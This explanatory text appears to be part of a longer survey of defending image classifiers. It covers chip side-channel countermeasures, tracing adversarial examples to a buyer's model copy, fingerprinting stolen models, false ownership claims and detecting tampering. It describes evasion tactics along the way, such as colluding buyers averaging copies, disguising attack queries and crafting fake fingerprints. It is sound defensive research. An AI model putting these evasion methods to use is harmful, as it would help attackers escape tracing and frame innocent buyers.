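Masking splits each sensitive number into random parts. To hide a logit of 41, an 8-bit chip could store 200 and 97, which add up to 297, or 41 after subtracting 256. The chip picks new parts each time, so neither part alone reveals the logit. It can add masked numbers without recombining their parts, but ReLU and the search for the largest logit depend on the whole number and need special circuits. An attacker can still measure both parts and combine the results, though this usually takes many more traces.

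Shuffling changes the order in which the chip processes neurons or logits. Kurian, Dubey and colleagues (2025) point out in *No TPU Left Behind* that this doesn't suit chips that process many values at once. Shuffling may also leave useful information exposed. An attacker who could read ten shuffled logits from one trace wouldn't know which class each one belonged to, but the label would reveal the class of the largest, and the gap between the largest two would show how close the picture was to the decision boundary. Shuffling would still hinder an attack that has to combine several traces of the same picture.

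A designer can also add electrical noise, but an attacker can make up for some of it with more traces. In simulations by Qaiss and colleagues, random errors with a typical size of 4 bits raised the number of traces needed for the 8-layer network from 5,000 to about 200,000. Errors of 8 bits raised it to about 400,000, and with errors of 16 bits, 800,000 traces were not enough. A designer can also use dual-rail logic, which sends every bit along with its opposite so that the number of ones stays the same, but this requires roughly twice as many wires.

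Most of these defences require new circuits, so they can't protect an ASIC that is already on sale. *No TPU Left Behind* offers a defence for an unmodified Edge TPU. The owner trains several versions of each layer's weights, and the chip picks one at random per layer for every picture. A set of measurements from different pictures therefore mixes signals from different weights. The Edge TPU can't skip the unused versions of a convolutional layer, so it computes them all and multiplies the unwanted results by zero.

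| Network | Versions of each protected layer | Time per picture | Model size | Change in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 2 | 3.4 times | 2.3 times | +0.6 |
| Digits | 8 | 5.1 times | 4.3 times | −0.5 |
| CIFAR-10 | 2 | 2.6 times | 2.1 times | −0.5 |
| EfficientNet, first two layers protected | 3 | 3.2 times | 1.04 times | −0.3 |

If the chip's power draw stays the same, the energy it uses per picture rises by the same factor as the time. The designer of a battery-powered camera would probably need a strong reason to accept that.

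The researchers tested the defence by comparing traces of one fixed picture with traces of random ones. A score above 4.5 means the traces differ detectably. With two versions per layer, the digit network's score fell from 312 to 101 in the second layer, but only from 155 to 152 in the first. The first layer processes the picture directly, and its signal depends heavily on the pixels, whichever weights the chip uses.

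Using eight versions that differed much more from each other brought most of the second layer's signal below 4.5. The first layer's highest score was 42. But this test used 20,000 traces, while the other used 100,000, and the score grows with the square root of the number of traces. With 100,000 traces, the score of 42 would be about 94, and a score just under 4.5 would be about 10.

Kurian and colleagues say that their defence protects weights, not inputs, so it probably wouldn't stop an attack like the one by Pankner and colleagues. It may not hide the logits either, because every version has to rank the classes similarly to stay accurate. A designer could mask only the search for the largest logit, which involves ten numbers in a digit classifier. That should add much less overhead than masking the whole network, but an attacker could still watch the neurons in the earlier layers.

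## Can an attack be traced to the model copy or the queries behind it?

Suppose someone defaces a stop sign so that passing self-driving cars classify it as a yield sign. As in the buyers-and-seller arrangement described earlier, the attacker designed the markings using the labels from their own copy of the classifier. Tracing the attack means working out which copy they used.

The investigator has a large advantage over the attacker because the seller can read every score inside the copies. If the classifier runs on the seller's servers, there may also be a record of the attacker's queries, and it can show which method the attacker used.

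### A bait network in each copy

Fang and colleagues built each copy from two networks that receive the same picture. The main classifier, C, is the same for every buyer, while a small network called a tracer, T, differs from buyer to buyer. Copy i adds their scores together:

M_i(x) = C(x) + α × T_i(x)

For each class, C gives a score between 0 and 1 and the tracer gives one between −1 and 1. The weight α is small, such as 0.15. The buyer sees only the class with the highest total.

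The tracer's scores change sharply when the picture changes slightly, so an attacker looking for the smallest change that flips the label tends to find one that works partly through the tracer. That change fits the attacked copy's tracer better than the tracers in other copies, even if it fools those copies too.

To make the bait sensitive, Fang and colleagues added faint noise to training pictures, at most 0.01 per pixel value, or about 2.5 brightness levels. They trained the tracer so that this noise would turn its list of scores by a chosen angle. In one test, tracing succeeded 31.8% of the time at 15 degrees, 98.0% at 75 degrees and 95.0% at 90 degrees. They used 75 degrees in their main experiments.

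The seller trains the tracer only once. Every buyer's tracer calculates the same list of numbers but assigns them to the classes in a different order.

Adding the tracer reduces accuracy slightly. With α = 0.15, it can shift the gap between two classes' scores by at most 0.3, so it can't change the prediction when the main classifier's top class leads by more than that. A ResNet18 classifier's accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 94.30% to 94.07%. The drop was larger on traffic signs with α raised to 0.2, where the accuracy of another design, VGG16, fell from 97.59% to 95.52%.

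### Three cars and one stop sign

Suppose three buyers' cars recognise stop signs, yield signs and speed limits. The investigator runs a picture of the defaced stop sign through the main classifier and gets scores of 0.42 for stop, 0.56 for yield and 0.02 for speed limit. The tracer's three numbers are 0.1, −0.6 and 0.7, which each copy assigns in its own order. (All these numbers are invented.)

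| | Copy 1 | Copy 2 | Copy 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tracer's scores (stop, yield, speed limit) | 0.1, −0.6, 0.7 | −0.6, 0.7, 0.1 | 0.7, 0.1, −0.6 |
| Totals with α = 0.15 | 0.435, 0.470, 0.125 | 0.330, 0.665, 0.035 | 0.525, 0.575, −0.070 |
| Label | yield | yield | yield |
| Tracer's yield score minus its stop score | −0.7 | 1.3 | −0.6 |

All three cars misread the sign, so their labels don't show which copy the attack came from. But only copy 2's tracer scores "yield" above "stop". The attack succeeded on the other two copies despite their tracers, because it also fooled the main classifier. The investigator therefore identifies copy 2 as the source.

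In general, the investigator picks the copy whose tracer most favours the wrong label over the original. For the defaced stop sign, the original label is obvious. When it is less obvious, Fang and colleagues take the class with the highest total as the wrong label and the runner-up as the original.

### How often the tracer points to the right copy

Fang and colleagues tested this with five copies, so a random guess would be right 20% of the time. For each setting, they used a label-only attack on one copy to make 1,000 adversarial examples. The table shows the share they traced to the correct copy. Mini-ImageNet is a 100-class selection of ImageNet photographs.

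| Classifier and pictures | α | Boundary Attack | HopSkipJump | QEBA | SurFree |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18, CIFAR-10 | 0.05 | 97.3% | 95.2% | 94.4% | 83.3% |
| ResNet18, CIFAR-10 | 0.15 | 98.0% | 97.5% | 98.0% | 95.9% |
| VGG16, CIFAR-10 | 0.05 | 85.7% | 87.3% | 73.1% | 70.0% |
| VGG16, CIFAR-10 | 0.15 | 97.8% | 90.2% | 92.8% | 94.2% |
| VGG19, mini-ImageNet | 0.05 | 80.6% | 81.7% | 80.6% | 85.7% |
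| VGG19, mini-ImageNet | 0.15 | 93.4% | 90.7% | 92.7% | 93.3% |

The 70.0% is the lowest rate in any of their settings. With α = 0.15, the lowest was 90.2%.

SurFree is often harder to trace, and Fang and colleagues think this is because of how it searches. HopSkipJump and QEBA follow the slope of the boundary, which the tracer strongly affects. SurFree doesn't estimate that slope, so the tracer is less likely to influence its search. This explanation fits the ResNet18 results well, but with VGG19 and α = 0.05, SurFree was the easiest of the four attacks to trace.

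These rates also include examples that fooled only the copy the attacker used, which are easy to trace and have no victims. With HopSkipJump and α = 0.15 on the ResNet18 classifier, 892 of the 1,000 examples were of this kind, and Fang and colleagues traced all of them. They traced only 81 (75%) of the 108 that also fooled other copies. Since an investigation would normally start with a victim, 75% is a better guide here than the overall 97.5%. The rate was higher for QEBA, where they traced 94% of the 342 examples that fooled other copies.

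A stronger tracer can also protect other buyers directly. When α rose from 0.05 to 0.15, the number of HopSkipJump examples that fooled other copies fell from 686 to 108. But the number for QEBA rose from 308 to 342, so sellers can't rely on this protection.

### More buyers and real signs

With more copies, some innocent buyer's tracer is more likely to favour the wrong label most strongly by chance. Fang and colleagues estimated the effect by randomly drawing one source tracer's score and several innocent tracers' scores, then counting how often the source's score was highest. For ten copies of the ResNet18 classifier on CIFAR-10, it was still highest more than 96% of the time. They didn't report results for the thousands of copies that a car maker might sell.

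The method also limits the number of copies, because any two tracers may assign the same number to the same class at most once. With K classes, there are K(K − 1) ordered pairs of different numbers that a copy can use for its first two classes, and two copies with the same pair would match twice. So there can be at most K(K − 1) copies, or 1,806 for a classifier of 43 traffic signs.

For ten classes, the formula gives 90, but the real limit is lower because a set of 90 would be equivalent to a geometric structure called a projective plane of order 10, which mathematicians showed in 1989 doesn't exist. Fang and colleagues suggest scrambling the tracer's input to create more copies. A seller could also give one copy to a whole batch of cars, but then tracing would identify only the batch.

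The defaced sign is harder to trace than the pictures in these experiments, which were all digital. A tracer that reacts strongly to changes of 2.5 brightness levels would probably also react to differences in light, distance and camera. If the investigator has only a photograph of the sign, the tracers' scores for it could differ a lot from their scores for the picture the attacker designed.

### Making attacks fail on other copies

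Before the tracer, several of the same researchers tried to stop attacks from spreading between copies. In *Mitigating Adversarial Attacks by Distributing Different Copies to Different Buyers*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2021) give each copy different weak spots, so an adversarial example found on one copy is unlikely to work on another.

Training each copy from a different random starting point already makes an attack on one copy less likely to work on another. On traffic signs, adversarial examples that HopSkipJump found on one copy worked on another 6.5% of the time. Zhang and colleagues reduced this to 0.5% by adding an "attractor" to each copy, which the seller can do without retraining the classifier. The attractor puts steep bumps and holes in the copy's scores. An attacker's search tends to end at a nearby hole, and the holes are in different places in each copy.

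If each attempt had an independent 0.5% chance of working, an attacker would need about 139 adversarial examples for an even chance of at least one success, compared with 11 if the chance were 6.5%. An attacker might be able to submit 139 pictures to a website without attracting the attention that defacing 139 road signs would. Because the few attacks that succeed still harm people, Fang and colleagues treat tracing as a second line of defence.

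### Copies that ignore different pixels

Cheng, Min and colleagues (2023) mark each copy with a random mask in *Identification of the Adversary from a Single Adversarial Example*. Hu, Cheng and Dou (2024) explain in *Identification of Collusive Adversaries from a Single Adversarial Example*, a student project at the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology, that each copy sets its own random selection of pixels to zero before classifying a picture. Changing those pixels doesn't affect the label, so many attacks leave them almost unchanged.

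The investigator subtracts the original picture from the adversarial example to find how much each pixel changed. Each copy's "innocence score" is the average size of the change across the pixels it ignores. The copy with the lowest score is the likely source.

Suppose a picture has four pixels. Copy 1 ignores pixels 1 and 4, copy 2 ignores 1, 3 and 4, and copy 3 ignores 2, 3 and 4. If an attack changes the four pixels by 0, 6, 5 and 1 brightness levels, the innocence scores are 0.5 for copy 1, 2 for copy 2 and 4 for copy 3. The attacker probably used copy 1, which has the lowest score.

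Random masks allow far more copies than tracers do, since a small colour photograph has 3,072 values and any selection of them can serve as a mask. In Cheng and colleagues' method, the seller adjusts only the first few layers of the network for each buyer, and all copies share the rest. The published code for *Identification of the Adversary from a Single Adversarial Example* makes 50 copies in its demonstration and discards adversarial examples that fool fewer than two of them, which avoids counting the easy cases.

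Hu and colleagues traced 91% to 97% of attacks by a single buyer to the right copy out of ten, again counting only adversarial examples that fooled another copy. Both attacks they tested use scores, so these figures may not hold for attackers who see only labels, though the published code also includes the label-only attacks HopSkipJump and Sign-OPT. An attack like RayS should be especially hard to trace this way because it changes every pixel value by the same amount, including those the copy ignores, so all the copies would have almost the same innocence score.

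Masks can also make a model less accurate. When Hu and colleagues hid about half of all pixel values from each copy, accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 91.9% to 89.7% for ResNet18 and from 91.0% to 80.9% for VGG16. They describe performance as largely intact in most cases, but few buyers would accept VGG16's ten-point loss.

The investigator also needs the original picture to calculate these scores, though Cheng and colleagues designed a separate method that works without it. Real road signs pose another problem, because the masks hide fixed positions in the camera's image. As a car approaches, the sign moves and grows in the image, so its markings no longer line up with the mask of the copy the attacker used.

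### Buyers who work together

Two buyers can make an attack harder to trace by altering a picture until it fools both of their copies. A change that works through one buyer's tracer may have no effect through the other's, because the two tracers assign their numbers to different classes. The buyers must therefore rely more on fooling the main classifier, which is the same in every copy. In Fang and colleagues' tests on CIFAR-10, tracing accuracy fell from 98.0% for one attacker to 50.0% for two.

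Fang and colleagues restored it to 97.5% by making the main classifiers different as well. They trained six classifiers so that the changes that most affect one have less effect on the others. They say an attack on two such copies then tends to fail on the rest, which also makes the attack easier to trace.

But the seller then has to train a main classifier for every buyer. Zhang and colleagues note that the work of training copies together to be different grows with the square of the number of copies, and that earlier experiments of this kind had produced only two and six copies. Their own attractors avoid this extra work. In a first test, the protection weakened gradually as more buyers joined the attack.

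With random masks, two buyers can each make an adversarial example from the same photograph and average the results. The averaged picture still has small changes in the pixels that both copies ignore. In the four-pixel example, suppose the buyer of copy 3 changes the pixels by 8, 1, 0 and 0 levels. Averaging this with the first buyer's changes gives 4, 3.5, 2.5 and 0.5. The investigator now calculates an innocence score for each pair of copies, using only the pixels that both ignore:

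| Pair of copies | Pixels both ignore | Innocence score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 1 and 4 | 2.25 |
| 1 and 3 | 4 | 0.5 |
| 2 and 3 | 3 and 4 | 1.5 |

The lowest score belongs to copies 1 and 3, the correct pair. Ten copies make 45 possible pairs, and Hu and colleagues named both buyers correctly in 56% to 85% of cases, depending on the attack, the classifier and the pictures. The results improved when they had several adversarial examples from the same buyers. But the investigator has to know how many buyers took part, and can't learn that from a defaced sign.

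### A leaked model that returns only labels

If someone leaks a copy and a stranger starts offering it as a service, the investigator can still open all the original copies, but can only submit pictures to that service and read its labels.

In *BlackCATT*, Rodríguez-Lois, Brau and colleagues (2026) study this problem in federated learning, where several organisations train a classifier together without sharing their data. A coordinator combines their work and gives each participant a copy. The coordinator also trains every copy to give secret labels, chosen at random for each participant, to the same set of strange pictures, called triggers.

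To trace a leak, the investigator submits the triggers and compares the answers with each participant's list. A match counts for more if the label was an unlikely choice. If the coordinator had a probability p of assigning the label that the leaked model gives, a participant's suspicion score changes by

+√((1 − p)/p) for a match, or −√(p/(1 − p)) for a mismatch

In this invented example, participant A leaked the model:

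| Trigger | Leaked model's label | Probability p | A's secret label | A's score | B's secret label | B's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | cat | 0.1 | cat | +3 | wolf | −0.33 |
| 2 | wolf | 0.5 | wolf | +1 | wolf | +1 |
| 3 | husky | 0.2 | husky | +2 | cat | −0.5 |
| Total | | | | 6 | | 0.17 |

An innocent participant matches with probability p, so the expected gains and losses cancel out. After t triggers, an innocent participant's total is typically within about √t of zero, or 16 for the 250 triggers that Rodríguez-Lois and colleagues used. The accusation threshold has to be much higher because one lucky match on a rare label can add more than 30 points. With 100 classes and a one-in-a-million chance of a false accusation, their formula gives a threshold of about 313. Someone who leaked an unaltered copy would score roughly 2,000.

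This scoring system is called a Tardos code. It can work despite collusion if the combined model answers each trigger with a label from one of the colluders' lists. Ordinary training doesn't ensure this. Participants have their copies' parameters, so two of them can average these to make a new model. The averaged model stays accurate on normal pictures, but its answers to the triggers may match neither list.

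In BlackCATT, the coordinator prepares for this during training by repeatedly averaging pairs of copies and training them so that the average still gives one of the two secret labels. It also alters the triggers to make the secret labels easier to learn.

Rodríguez-Lois and colleagues tested the method with 20 participants and simulated 100 collusions in each setting. For a ResNet18 classifier on CIFAR-100, they identified at least one culprit every time, whether two or five participants had averaged their final copies. For VGG16 on CIFAR-10, they caught every pair but missed 54% of the groups of five.

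Participants who leak a model early are harder to catch. After 250 of the 1,500 training rounds, the CIFAR-100 classifier was already 68.9% accurate, compared with 70.2% at the end. When two participants averaged copies from round 250, the final triggers missed them 72% of the time, compared with 8% for the triggers from round 250. So the coordinator should keep old sets of triggers, though trying several sets raises the risk of a false accusation.

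The experiments produced no false accusations when the allowed chance of error was one in a million. To test the formula, Rodríguez-Lois and colleagues also allowed a 10% chance. At that setting, they accused an innocent participant in at most 4.2% of leaks and accused someone over an unrelated model 8.4% of the time.

Buyers of sealed chips would have to extract the parameters before they could average their copies. They could instead train a lookalike from the chips' labels. A lookalike trained on ordinary photographs might never learn the secret labels, because BlackCATT's standard triggers look like random noise. The operator of a stolen model could also refuse to label pictures that look like noise. Triggers made from paintings are less obvious, but they made tracing less efficient and slightly reduced the model's accuracy.

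### Recognising an attack from its queries

If a service stores the queries it receives, an investigator can study how the attacker searched. HopSkipJump, for example, tries many random steps in a row, then runs a binary search. An attack profile summarises such patterns so that an investigator can recognise the same method later.

Gao and colleagues built SEA to make these profiles. Starting from the finished adversarial example, SEA finds stored queries that closely resemble it, then others that resemble those. It then calculates the change from each query to the next. These changes show the attacker's method more clearly than the images themselves. Gao and colleagues defined 12 kinds of step, including several types of random noise, a search along a line and an exact repeat of the previous query.

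SEA describes each attack with a hidden Markov model, which represents a process that moves between hidden states with fixed probabilities and produces visible signs. Here the hidden states are the kinds of step, and the visible signs are the changes between queries. The attack's profile is a 12 × 12 table that gives, for each kind of step, the probability of each kind coming next.

A version with two kinds of step, noise (N) and line search (L), shows how SEA compares attacks. These probabilities are invented:

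| | N then N | N then L | L then L | L then N |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack A (long runs) | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Attack B (frequent switching) | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Suppose the log shows N, N, N, N, L, L. Attack A would produce these five moves with probability 0.95³ × 0.05 × 0.9, or 3.9%, and attack B with probability 0.3³ × 0.7 × 0.5, or 0.9%. If both attacks were equally likely beforehand, A is about four times as likely as B after these six queries. In practice, the kind of step that produced each change is uncertain, so SEA adds up the probabilities of all the possible sequences.

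Gao and colleagues tested SEA on 11 versions of eight attacks, five of which use only labels. After recording each version once, SEA correctly identified its next appearance 91% to 93% of the time on ImageNet and 80% to 83% on CIFAR-10. Accuracy rose to over 95% on ImageNet and 90% on CIFAR-10 as SEA recorded more attacks.

The profiles were detailed enough to reveal programming mistakes. SEA showed that two attacks in a popular software library, ART, sent many more repeated queries than the same attacks in another library. Gao and colleagues traced this to three bugs, which made over half the queries duplicates. An investigator could use such a quirk to tell which library an attacker had used.

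An attacker can disguise an attack's queries, but SEA can learn to recognise the disguise. When Gao and colleagues mixed HopSkipJump's queries with noisy dummy ones, SEA initially identified HopSkipJump only 56% to 59% of the time. After recording one disguised attack, it recognised the next every time. An attacker could therefore make identification less reliable by changing the disguise for each attack, though each new disguise takes some work.

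SEA is less reliable on completely new attacks. By default, it labels a new attack as the most similar known one. With a similarity threshold added, its top result was "unknown" for only 46% of new attacks. Its ability to find an attack's queries also needs a harder test. Gao and colleagues hid each attack among 1,000 unrelated photographs, but a busy website may receive millions, including many similar pictures from honest users.

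### When the log is missing

SEA has to store the queries themselves, because the short hashed fingerprints that Blacklight keeps for live monitoring can't show how one picture differs from the next. A 224 × 224 colour photograph takes up about 150 kilobytes uncompressed, so 10,000 queries need 1.5 gigabytes. Shrinking each picture to 32 × 32 reduces this to 31 megabytes, and SEA could still reach 90% accuracy on pictures this small after recording several examples of each attack.

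A cloud provider can easily store that much, though privacy rules may forbid it. An offline chip may keep no log. If the colour-photograph chip described earlier kept the last 1,000 small pictures in 3 megabytes of memory, it could overwrite them all in about half a second, so a buyer could erase the evidence just by running the chip on ordinary photographs.

Even a complete log on a victim's car would show only the defaced sign, since the attacker ran the search on their own copy of the model. Gao and colleagues say that SEA can't analyse attacks prepared on one model and used on another. To analyse the road sign attack, SEA would need the queries sent to the attacker's copy.

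Some researchers have tried to identify the attack method from the finished image alone. Ambati and colleagues (2023), in *PRAT*, look for traces that different attacks leave in an adversarial example and try to identify the exact attack or the family it belongs to. Gao and colleagues object that such methods must learn from thousands of examples of an attack, while SEA can start with one recorded search.

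A finished adversarial example can also contain clues about the kind of model used to make it, which helps when the investigator has no list of copies to check. In one experiment, researchers attacked 135 classifiers and trained a network to infer four traits of each classifier from the resulting adversarial examples: its architecture, the size of its convolution kernels, its activation function and the share of its weights set to zero. The network worked on new examples made under the same attack settings, but was less reliable when the settings changed. This method might suggest a type of classifier, but many products could share all four traits.

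### From a copy to a person

Fang and colleagues' rule always picks a copy, even if the attacker didn't use one. Suppose attackers designed 100 defaced signs on buyers' copies and another 100 on a surrogate they had trained themselves. A method that is 98% accurate would trace 98 of the first 100 to the right copy. It would trace the other two, and all 100 signs from the surrogate, to innocent buyers, so only 49% of its results would be correct.

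Requiring a minimum score before accusing anyone would help. In Fang and colleagues' CIFAR-10 test with ResNet18, the source copy's tracer usually scored much higher than those of innocent copies. The best cut-off would flag source copies 92.5 percentage points more often than innocent ones, for example 95% against 2.5%. But with 1,000 innocent buyers, a 2.5% rate would still flag about 25 of them. BlackCATT's threshold is easier to defend because it starts from a stated risk of false accusation. However, its formula assumes that the triggers are independent of the labels, and altering the triggers during training may break that assumption.

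Someone who extracts a copy's parameters from the chip could also remove the tracer and search for an attack using only the main classifier. The attack would then be no more connected to that copy than to any other, and the investigator might accuse another buyer.

Even a correct trace identifies only the copy. The registered buyer may have sold the car, lent it to someone or taken it to a garage where a mechanic ran the search. A cloud log may identify an account, but several employees may share it or a thief may have its password. An attack profile is even weaker evidence of who was responsible, because two strangers who download the same attack software and keep its default settings will produce almost the same profile. Gao and colleagues don't claim that SEA can identify an attacker. An investigator would need other evidence for that, such as service records for the car, login addresses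 for the account or camera footage of someone painting the sign.

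## What can an owner, customer or inspector establish from labels alone?

Someone who can only query a sealed chip or a cloud service may still need to check what is inside it. A company may suspect that a rival's product contains the company's classifier. A customer may want to know whether a service runs on the hardware they are paying for, and a safety inspector may worry that a model has a hidden flaw. Labels can help all three, but the company and the customer each need a copy of the model they expect to find, to compare its labels with the ones they receive.

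### Fingerprints near the decision boundary

Two good classifiers agree on most ordinary pictures, so agreement on clear photographs of wolves is weak evidence that one is a copy. They disagree more often near the decision boundary, whose exact position depends partly on chance during training. Owners therefore often choose inputs near the boundary for a model fingerprint, which is a set of inputs whose labels identify a particular model.

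The two-pixel camera shows how near they should be. Suppose the owner's camera labels a picture bright when x + 2y is above 1.2. A thief copies it and raises the threshold to 1.22. A rival independently designs a camera that labels a picture bright when x + y is above 0.8.

| Picture | Owner's camera | Thief's camera | Rival's camera |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.9, 0.9) | bright | bright | bright |
| (0.2, 0.505) | bright | dark | dark |
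| (0.2, 0.53) | bright | bright | dark |
| (0.7, 0.22) | dark | dark | bright |

The picture (0.9, 0.9) is too far from the boundary to distinguish the cameras, and (0.2, 0.505) is so close that the thief's small adjustment changed its label. The last two pictures make a good fingerprint because the thief's camera gives both the same labels as the owner's camera, while the rival's camera labels both differently.

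*IPGuard* (Cao, Jia and Gong, 2019) finds such inputs by changing a training picture until a chosen wrong class leads the original class by a small margin, k. A larger k helps the fingerprint survive changes to the model, but also makes unrelated models more likely to match it. The owner needs full access only to their own model. To test a suspect product, they submit 100 of these pictures and count how many labels match their own model's.

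The researchers made altered copies of each model by retraining it or removing some of its weights or filters. The table shows the share of the copies' labels that matched the original's.

| Pictures | Altered copies | Unrelated models |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 71–100% | 0–9% |
| CIFAR-100 | 99–100% | 0–2% |
| ImageNet | 90–100% | 0–1% |

The 71% came from a copy with 7 of every 16 filters removed in most of its layers. For each CIFAR dataset, the unrelated models included 50 with the same architecture and training data as the original but a different random starting point. Fingerprints made with a standard method for generating adversarial examples worked much worse on CIFAR-10, where some unrelated models matched 78% of them and one altered copy matched only 74%.

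Cao and colleagues did not test lookalike models that an attacker trains on the original's answers, and they suggest that a thief might escape detection by training a new network to imitate the stolen one. A low match rate therefore doesn't prove that a model is original. An owner also can't tell from a high match rate which customer leaked the model, because unmarked copies all have the same fingerprint.

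### Fingerprints made of ordinary pictures

A product may also reject or clean up pictures that lie unusually close to the boundary. Maho, Furon and Le Merrer (2022) avoid this problem in *FBI* by using unmodified photographs. They studied 35 published ImageNet classifiers and 1,046 altered versions of them.

If the tester has a copy of every model that the product might contain, they can choose each photograph to rule out as many as possible. Suppose there are four candidates:

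| Photograph | Model A | Model B | Model C | Model D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | wolf | wolf | wolf | husky |
| 2 | wolf | husky | cat | husky |
| 3 | cat | cat | husky | husky |

If all four candidates are equally likely, photograph 1 leaves an average of 2.5, photograph 2 leaves 1.5 and photograph 3 leaves 2, so the tester starts with photograph 2. If the answer is "husky", photograph 1 then separates B from D.

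With this method, Maho and colleagues needed at most three queries to confirm or reject a suspicion about one model, and at most five to identify a model without a prior suspicion. In a few cases they couldn't tell two versions of the same model apart, because their labels matched on every photograph. The tester needs a large collection of photographs, since only about 0.3% of them could settle a suspicion on their own. When the product returned its top five classes in order instead of a single label, as FINN's default setting does, one query was enough to identify the original model 90% of the time.

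A thief may have altered the model in a way that the tester has never seen. In that case, Maho and colleagues look for shared mistakes. They record whether the known model and the suspect label each photograph correctly, then calculate the distance between the two models:

distance = 1 − I/H

H is the entropy of a model's record of right and wrong answers, which measures how unpredictable the record is. The distance uses the smaller of the two models' values. I is the mutual information, which measures how much one record helps predict the other. Suppose the known model gets 50 of 100 photographs right. If the suspect gets 45 of those 50 right and 5 of the other 50, the distance is 0.47. If it gets 25 of each 50 right, the records are unrelated and the distance is 1.

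With about 160 queries, this method recognised 95% of altered versions and wrongly matched 5% of unrelated models. With 100 queries, it recognised 91%, compared with 67% for a version of IPGuard. IPGuard did much worse here than in its designers' own tests, probably because Maho and colleagues included harder alterations. One such alteration adds random noise to each picture several times and combines the resulting labels, which disturbs the boundary that IPGuard relies on.

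Ordinary photographs are also easier to use on a chip that accepts only whole-number pixel values. But the method needs a task on which good models still make mistakes, so it would work poorly on a digit classifier that is almost always right.

### What agreement is worth as evidence

A match is strong evidence only if an unrelated model would probably have given a different label. Suppose a copy gives the expected label 95% of the time on two sets of inputs, and an unrelated model does so 20% of the time near the boundary and 80% of the time on ordinary pictures. (All these rates are invented.)

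| | Near the boundary | Ordinary pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Copy gives the expected label | 95% | 95% |
| Unrelated model gives the expected label | 20% | 80% |
| Effect of a match on the odds of copying | × 4.75 | × 1.19 |
| Effect of a mismatch on the odds of copying | ÷ 16 | ÷ 4 |

If a classifier matches the original on eight of ten pictures near the boundary, the odds that it is a copy are multiplied by 4.75⁸/16², or about 1,000. Eight matches on ten ordinary pictures divide the odds by about four, because a copy should have matched more often. With 100 ordinary pictures, 95 matches would multiply the odds by about 12,000.

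The conclusion also depends on how likely a stolen copy was before the test. If the owner tests products at random and only one in 10,000 contains a stolen copy, a product that matches the owner's model on eight of ten inputs near the boundary has only about a 9% chance of containing one. If a former employee took the model's files to the company that makes the product, the chance is far higher with the same eight matches.

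These calculations treat the inputs as independent, which is rarely quite true. Two companies may also have retrained the same public model. Their products might then agree near the boundary even though neither company copied the other, so the owner should check the fingerprint against that public model too.

### False claims of ownership

A dishonest company can build its fingerprint from adversarial examples that also fool other companies' models, then present the shared wrong labels as proof of theft. Liu, Zhang, Szyller and colleagues (2023), in *False Claims against Model Ownership Resolution*, showed that such claims succeed against several kinds of ownership test. One of their false claims was against Amazon's Rekognition service.

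A company can choose fingerprint examples that make independent models look like copies of its own. Registering the fingerprint with a third party beforehand doesn't prevent this, because the company can register those same examples. *FIT-Print* (2025) reports such attacks on three fingerprinting methods. By the methods' own measures, independent models looked about as close to the accuser's model as real copies did, or closer.

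In the invented example, suppose a dishonest accuser picks inputs on which unrelated models give the "expected" label 90% of the time instead of 20%. Eight matches out of ten would be slight evidence against copying, but a judge who believed the 20% figure would multiply the odds of copying by 1,000. A judge can guard against this by running the accuser's inputs on several models known to be independent. If those models match as well, the fingerprint is not evidence of copying.

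### Has someone altered the model?

An owner who has already sold a device may want to know whether someone has changed the model inside it. To find out, the owner needs inputs whose labels change if the model is altered even slightly. In the camera example, the thief's adjustment changed the label of the picture (0.2, 0.505), which makes that picture a poor fingerprint but a good test for tampering.

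Le Merrer and Trédan (2019), in *TamperNN*, call such inputs markers. The owner stores each marker's original label and later queries the device. If each marker independently has a probability p of changing its label after tampering, the chance that at least one of s markers does so is

1 − (1 − p)^s

For a 99% chance of detection, the owner needs 7 markers if p is 50%, but 459 if p is 1%.

The researchers tried several ways of finding good markers. One slightly changes all the weights in the owner's copy and keeps the test pictures whose labels change. Another makes adversarial examples with very small changes that put them just across the boundary. The simplest fills a picture with random black and white pixels. Training barely constrains how a model labels such patterns, so the boundary around them moves easily.

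They tested the random patterns on a digit classifier with an added backdoor. The alteration lowered the classifier's accuracy by less than one percentage point and changed the labels of only about 5% of ordinary digits, but it changed the labels of about 46% of the random patterns. By the formula, ten ordinary digits would reveal the tampering 42% of the time, and ten random patterns would reveal it 99.8% of the time.

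Small enough alterations can escape notice. In one test, Le Merrer and Trédan set a digit classifier's smallest weights to zero. With a cut-off of 0.003, they found no test picture that changed label. At 0.004, the model's accuracy changed slightly, but none of their 100 markers changed label. Nobody can detect an alteration from labels if the altered model gives the same label as the original on every input.

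The owner also has to keep the markers secret, since an attacker who knew them could train the altered model to preserve their labels. Le Merrer and Trédan say that false alarms can't happen if the original model always gives the same answer to the same input. That holds only while the model stays on the same kind of hardware, because a different processor can change the label of an input very close to the boundary.

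### Which hardware computed the label?

Computers usually run neural networks with limited numerical precision, so the order of addition can affect the result. Suppose a machine keeps three significant digits and has to add 1.00 and four copies of 0.004. If it starts with 1.00, it rounds 1.004 back to 1.00 after each addition. If it adds the small numbers first, it gets 0.016, and the total of 1.016 rounds to 1.02.

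Different processors and programs arrange sums differently, so the same model can produce slightly different logits on different machines. The argmax is nearly always the same, so the labels don't reveal the difference. If wolf leads husky by 0.2, a difference of 0.02 doesn't change the label. But if the sum above is the wolf logit and the husky logit is 1.01, one machine returns "husky" and the other "wolf".

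Schlögl, Kupek and Böhme (2021), in *Forensicability of Deep Neural Network Inference Pipelines*, used this effect to tell machines apart. They ran three image classifiers in nine processor environments, of which three were their own computers and six were rented from Google and Amazon. When they could see the probabilities, the environments fell into four groups on handwritten digits and six on each of the other two tasks. Environments in the same group produced identical outputs.

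To make the differences between machines visible in the labels, the researchers altered test pictures until the model's top two classes were almost tied, aiming for a confidence gap of 0.00000001. They calculated each step with full access to the model, made the steps smaller as the gap closed, and reversed direction if they crossed the boundary between the classes. The model labelled one of these pictures "9" on an Intel machine and "4" on an AMD machine.

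They made 100 such pictures for each task. The label changed between machines for 48% of the handwritten digits (MNIST), 12% of the clothing pictures (Fashion-MNIST) and 3% of the CIFAR-10 photographs. Even 3% is usable, because an investigator can test the pictures on known machines first and keep only the ones that work. However, the investigator must know the model's architecture and weights to make the pictures.

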